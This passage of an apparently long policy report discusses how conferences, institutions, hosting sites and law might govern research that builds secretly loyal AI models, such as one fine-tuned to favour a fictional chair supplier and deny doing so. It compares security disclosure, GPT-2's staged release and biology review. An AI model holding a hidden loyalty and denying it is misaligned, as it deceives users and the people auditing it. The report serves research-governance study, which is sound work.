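| A site that hosts models | After someone uploads the files | Remove its own copy |
| A government | Whenever a law or funding condition applies | Withhold money or impose penalties |

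By the time a conference or hosting site receives the work, the model exists and the paper may already be online. In AI research, usually only an institution or a funder can change the experiment itself.

### Institutions, laboratories and funders

No university, AI company or funder appears to have published a rule about models with hidden objectives in particular, but more general rules still apply. NeurIPS (2026) reminds contributors in its handbook for authors and reviewers that they must also meet any review requirements set by their funders and research institutions. These requirements vary, so a research group should ask its research office and read its grant agreement before it trains any model.

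A university ethics board may not be much help in preventing misuse. NeurIPS tells authors to follow their institution's procedures when people take part in an experiment. If researchers asked volunteers to shop using advice from a model with a hidden objective, a board would want to know whether the deception could hurt them. But if the researchers only train the model and send it automated questions, there are no participants, and the board may see no reason to ask who could misuse the method later.

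A company has much more control over its researchers' work, because it owns the computers, the weights and usually the results. It can hold back a paper for safety or commercial reasons, and outsiders will rarely learn which.

### What NeurIPS and ICML require

NeurIPS has the more explicit rule on risky releases. Under its Code of Ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards for controlled use, such as requiring people to accept a code of conduct before they get access. Authors should also disclose whether their approach could help someone deceive people for purposes such as fraud. They must complete a checklist that covers societal impact, but they don't have to write a separate section on broader impacts. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

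Under the same code, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. The code does not rank this duty against the duty on safeguards. The group plans to give its training code and settings to only one outside team. This is a safeguard, but it makes the work harder to reproduce. The group should explain in the paper why it is withholding the code and settings, and report whether the outside team got the same result.

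ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, but many authors can use a stock sentence saying that none of the work's consequences needs highlighting. ICML allows this when the consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, and warns that the choice will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper. An author who explains how to make a model hide its goal could hardly use the sentence honestly.

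In a separate document, *Research Ethics*, ICML's organisers expect authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods and encourage them to propose ways of reducing those risks. Authors don't have to cover every speculative misuse of a general-purpose method. This exception would be a poor excuse for the office-chair paper, even though fine-tuning is a general-purpose method, because a dishonest supplier would only have to change a name to misuse the work. ICML sets no rule of its own on controlled release but refers authors to the NeurIPS code for a fuller discussion.

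In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including supplementary material, along with the reviews and the authors' replies. If the group submits its full training settings and removes them from the final version, readers can still find them in the original, along with any settings the group reveals in its replies to reviewers. The group must therefore leave sensitive details out from the start. If reviewers need to see them, it should ask the programme chairs for a confidential arrangement before sending anything.

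At both conferences, reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper for an ethics committee. The committee can comment on the paper, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, in extreme cases. NeurIPS may also investigate after publication, revoke a paper's status and inform the authors' institutions. Neither conference's rules include figures on how often the organisers have used these powers, and the NeurIPS code has no test for when a risk of misuse counts as high. Both conferences also let authors post papers online before review, so a method may already be public when the paper is rejected.

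ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language processing conferences, also expects a checklist and a discussion of possible harms. These rules can change every year. ICML's 2026 deadline passed in January, so a group writing an ICML paper now will need the rules for the next conference.

### Hosting sites and the law

No model-hosting site appears to have published a rule specifically about hidden objectives, but a site can still remove its own copy of a model under its general terms. A research group that uploads a model trained to favour one office-chair supplier and deny doing so should label it clearly, because anyone who found it without an explanation could reasonably take it for an attack.

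No government appears to require approval before researchers publish a method for installing a hidden objective, though other laws may apply. ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it is relevant, and notes that the Act bans systems that deceptively manipulate people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A model that recommends chairs from a fictional company seems unlikely to meet that description. Researchers who want to release a model that covertly encourages violence have good reason to get legal advice first.

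### Whom would one notify?

Computer security has a much more settled practice for publishing dangerous findings. Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, describe three options for someone who discovers a flaw:

- *Private disclosure* tells only the party responsible, who may then ignore the report.
- *Full disclosure* publishes everything at once. This forces the responsible party to act but gives attackers time to use the flaw before anyone has fixed it.
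- *Responsible disclosure*, also known as coordinated disclosure, starts with a private report and sets a deadline after which the researchers publish. It is the accepted standard among security researchers.

Disclosure relies more on custom than on written rules. Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026 and found that most did not address specific disclosure requirements. Yet 16 of the 23 security papers they sampled reported a disclosure, compared with 4 of the 19 privacy papers. The samples are small, and some authors may have notified someone without mentioning it. But the difference suggests that reviewers can establish a norm without a detailed rule, and that a closely related field may not adopt it.

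Koch and colleagues doubt that the process carries over well to privacy research. Applying it to hidden objectives raises similar problems, the first of which is deciding whom to tell. Koch and colleagues name four kinds of responsible party, and each has a rough counterpart for the office-chair model.

| Whom security researchers notify | Counterpart for the office-chair model | What that party could do |
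|---|---|---|
| The supplier of a faulty component | The company that published the original weights | Very little, since it can't stop people from fine-tuning their copies |
| The developer of the product | A shop that builds an assistant on an altered model | Compare the model with the original and replace it |
| The platform that distributes the product | The hosting site | Remove or label altered models that it knows about |
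| The authorities | A national cybersecurity agency | Warn buyers |

AI developers could not patch the method itself, which would probably work on many models, including some not yet trained. Giving the original model's developer 90 days' notice would do little except delay the paper.

Coordinated disclosure still makes sense for specific flaws that the group discovers. If a company's fine-tuning service accepted training data that it should have refused, the group should notify the company and set a deadline, because the company can change its checks. The same applies if a widely used auditing tool has a fault that its makers can repair. A reviewer can ask the authors to separate such flaws from the general method and hold back only those.

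Some researchers have suggested withholding potentially harmful results until an effective countermeasure, rather than a patch, is ready. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* described this idea in 2018. Nobody can say when such a countermeasure will be ready for hidden objectives.

### Staged release and GPT-2

Axios also reported a disagreement that has continued since. Brent Hecht, a professor at Northwestern University, wanted researchers to publish harmful results with a discussion of policies or technologies that could limit the damage. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, thought researchers should withhold results in rare cases. Scharre's example was a finding that is hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

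OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, as a compromise between publishing and withholding it. It started with only the smallest of four versions in February 2019, added larger ones over the following months while it and outside researchers studied how people might misuse them, and published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, two Brown University students had already released a replication. OpenAI said that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have prevented harm, but the model may also never have been very dangerous, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing.

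Staging a release by model size would work less well for a hidden objective. Each larger version of GPT-2 could write better text and cost more to reproduce. An attacker would want the method behind the office-chair model, and could learn as much about it from a small version as from a large one. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty appeared about equally often at all three model sizes. A staged release of such work should therefore go item by item, as the university group's does, and not by model size.

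### What biology reviews before an experiment

Biology has a system for reviewing some dual-use research before it begins, and the United States changed its version in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research, is based on the view that some experiments' risks outweigh their benefits, so nobody should do them at home or abroad. It mainly targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment.

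Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, sets out the main requirements:

- Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research.
- They may fund research that only might fall into that category, but it must first pass enhanced institutional and federal review. This includes a risk-benefit analysis, a plan to reduce the risks and an assessment by an independent body.
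- Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must check all their proposed and ongoing research in the field, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year.
- Those who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. False statements about compliance may also expose them to claims under the False Claims Act.

Agencies had up to 120 days to issue guidance on applying the policy. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's scheduled start, so there is no enforcement record yet. The same article reports fears among infectious-disease experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter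 regulation worry that the policy's vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will support.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not cover hidden objectives in AI models and barely covers AI in biology. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, interprets it as not applying to purely computational work unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI-enabled biology instead of barring funding for it.

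AI reviewers could borrow the new biology policy's method of deciding what to review. The old system relied mainly on a list of pathogens, while the new one is based on whether a project is intended to produce a dangerous outcome, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of doing so. AI research has no equivalent of a pathogen list, but reviewers could name outcomes that call for extra care, such as a loyalty to a real principal or a hidden objective that reliably survives further training. They would first have to agree on those outcomes, and vague descriptions would make the rules as hard to interpret as the biology policy.

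Enforcement would transfer less well to AI. A ban on federal funding matters to a biologist who needs an expensive laboratory, but the university group needed only publicly available model weights and modest computing power. Much of the research on hidden objectives also comes from private companies. The biology policy has a similar gap, and Jones Day (2026) quotes its acknowledgement that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities would take new legislation. Checking every project would also be much harder in AI because researchers can fine-tune several models in an afternoon.

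A voluntary framework from RAND looks easier to adapt because it deals with hazardous information and not the physical dangers of laboratory work. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) propose reviewing a project before, during and after the research. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use the scores to place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. A high-risk project might continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the institution would stop it. An independent group checks the judgements. Atanda and colleagues based the framework on published work and discussions with RAND experts. These sources are a sensible start, but they don't show how well the scores predict harm.

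### Programmes that invite newcomers

In July 2026, Apart Research and Lamerton's group Formation Research organised the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, a weekend event open to people with no experience of secret loyalties. They asked teams to produce reproducible secretly loyal models, test ways of detecting them or study how feasible attacks would be. According to the listing for the Montréal site, engineers comfortable with fine-tuning open-weight models were welcome, and promising projects would have a path to publication. The listing included no rules for handling hazardous results, though the organisers may have given participants rules elsewhere.

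MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers a longer project on the same subject, with Lamerton and Kwon as mentors. Fellows will build secretly loyal models, including ones meant to test human oversight, and try to detect them. The mentors look for machine learning experience and the ability to think like an attacker and an auditor. Their project description includes no rules on hazards or publication and no information about who decides what to release, though MATS may have rules for the whole programme.

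Three months earlier, Apart had described much clearer arrangements for a biosecurity hackathon. The organisers planned to check every submission for information hazards before making it public and to restrict any code or data that lowered barriers to misuse (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). They also ruled out tracks that would have directly tested biosafety measures, and scheduled a session on responsible disclosure.

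A dangerous pathogen could do far more damage than today's secretly loyal models, so the stricter treatment of biology is understandable. But checking submissions before release would make sense for the newer event too. Such checks need no advance approval, and the April hackathon planned to do them with more than 100 teams. Organisers could also give auditing teams finished models with fictional principals, so that only the construction teams would need to learn how to build a secretly loyal model.

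### Whether to review the work before it starts

The best argument for early review is that changes are easier to make before the experiment. A reviewer could ask the university group to use a fictional supplier, build decoys for measuring false alarms, store the weights securely and keep the training settings in a separate file. After the experiment, some of these changes would require retraining the model. Authors who have spent a year on a project also have strong reasons to publish it. The bird-flu controversy that Atanda and colleagues recall from 2011 arose after scientists in the US and the Netherlands had engineered mutant viruses, when people could still debate who should read the results but it was too late to consider whether anyone should make the viruses.

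However, early review can be slow. Atanda and colleagues blame slow and opaque procedures for the small number of biosecurity projects that went through earlier US review. A long delay would be especially awkward in AI research, where an agent might reconstruct a method before the review is finished.

Review can also favour large laboratories. If reviewers decide against publication, a company with its own auditors can continue the work in private and use what it learns to protect its products, while outside auditors get nothing. Large institutions can also afford compliance staff that a two-person auditing firm can't. If reviewers come mainly from leading companies, those companies may decide what their critics can study.

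Experiments are also hard to judge in advance, because nobody knows yet whether a hidden objective will survive further training or whether auditors will find it. A reviewer who wrongly considers a project too dangerous may never discover the mistake, because nobody will run the experiment. If the project goes ahead but the method stays secret, other researchers can't check the claim that the method is too dangerous to publish.

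These objections are strong enough to rule out requiring advance approval for every model organism, but not to rule out a short advance review of the riskier ones. A project should get this review if it involves a real principal, attempts a broad loyalty, or aims to defeat a safeguard that people currently rely on. At least one reviewer should come from outside the institution and have no competing product. The reviewers should answer within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and give reasons that the authors can challenge. Every hidden-objective project, whether or not it had an early review, should be reviewed before release, when there are results to judge.

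The office-chair project would not need the early review, since its supplier is fictional and its objective is fairly narrow. The group could still send a one-page plan to a colleague at another university before training begins. The plan should also name who will review the release, because after the experiment the group will be tempted to choose someone likely to approve.
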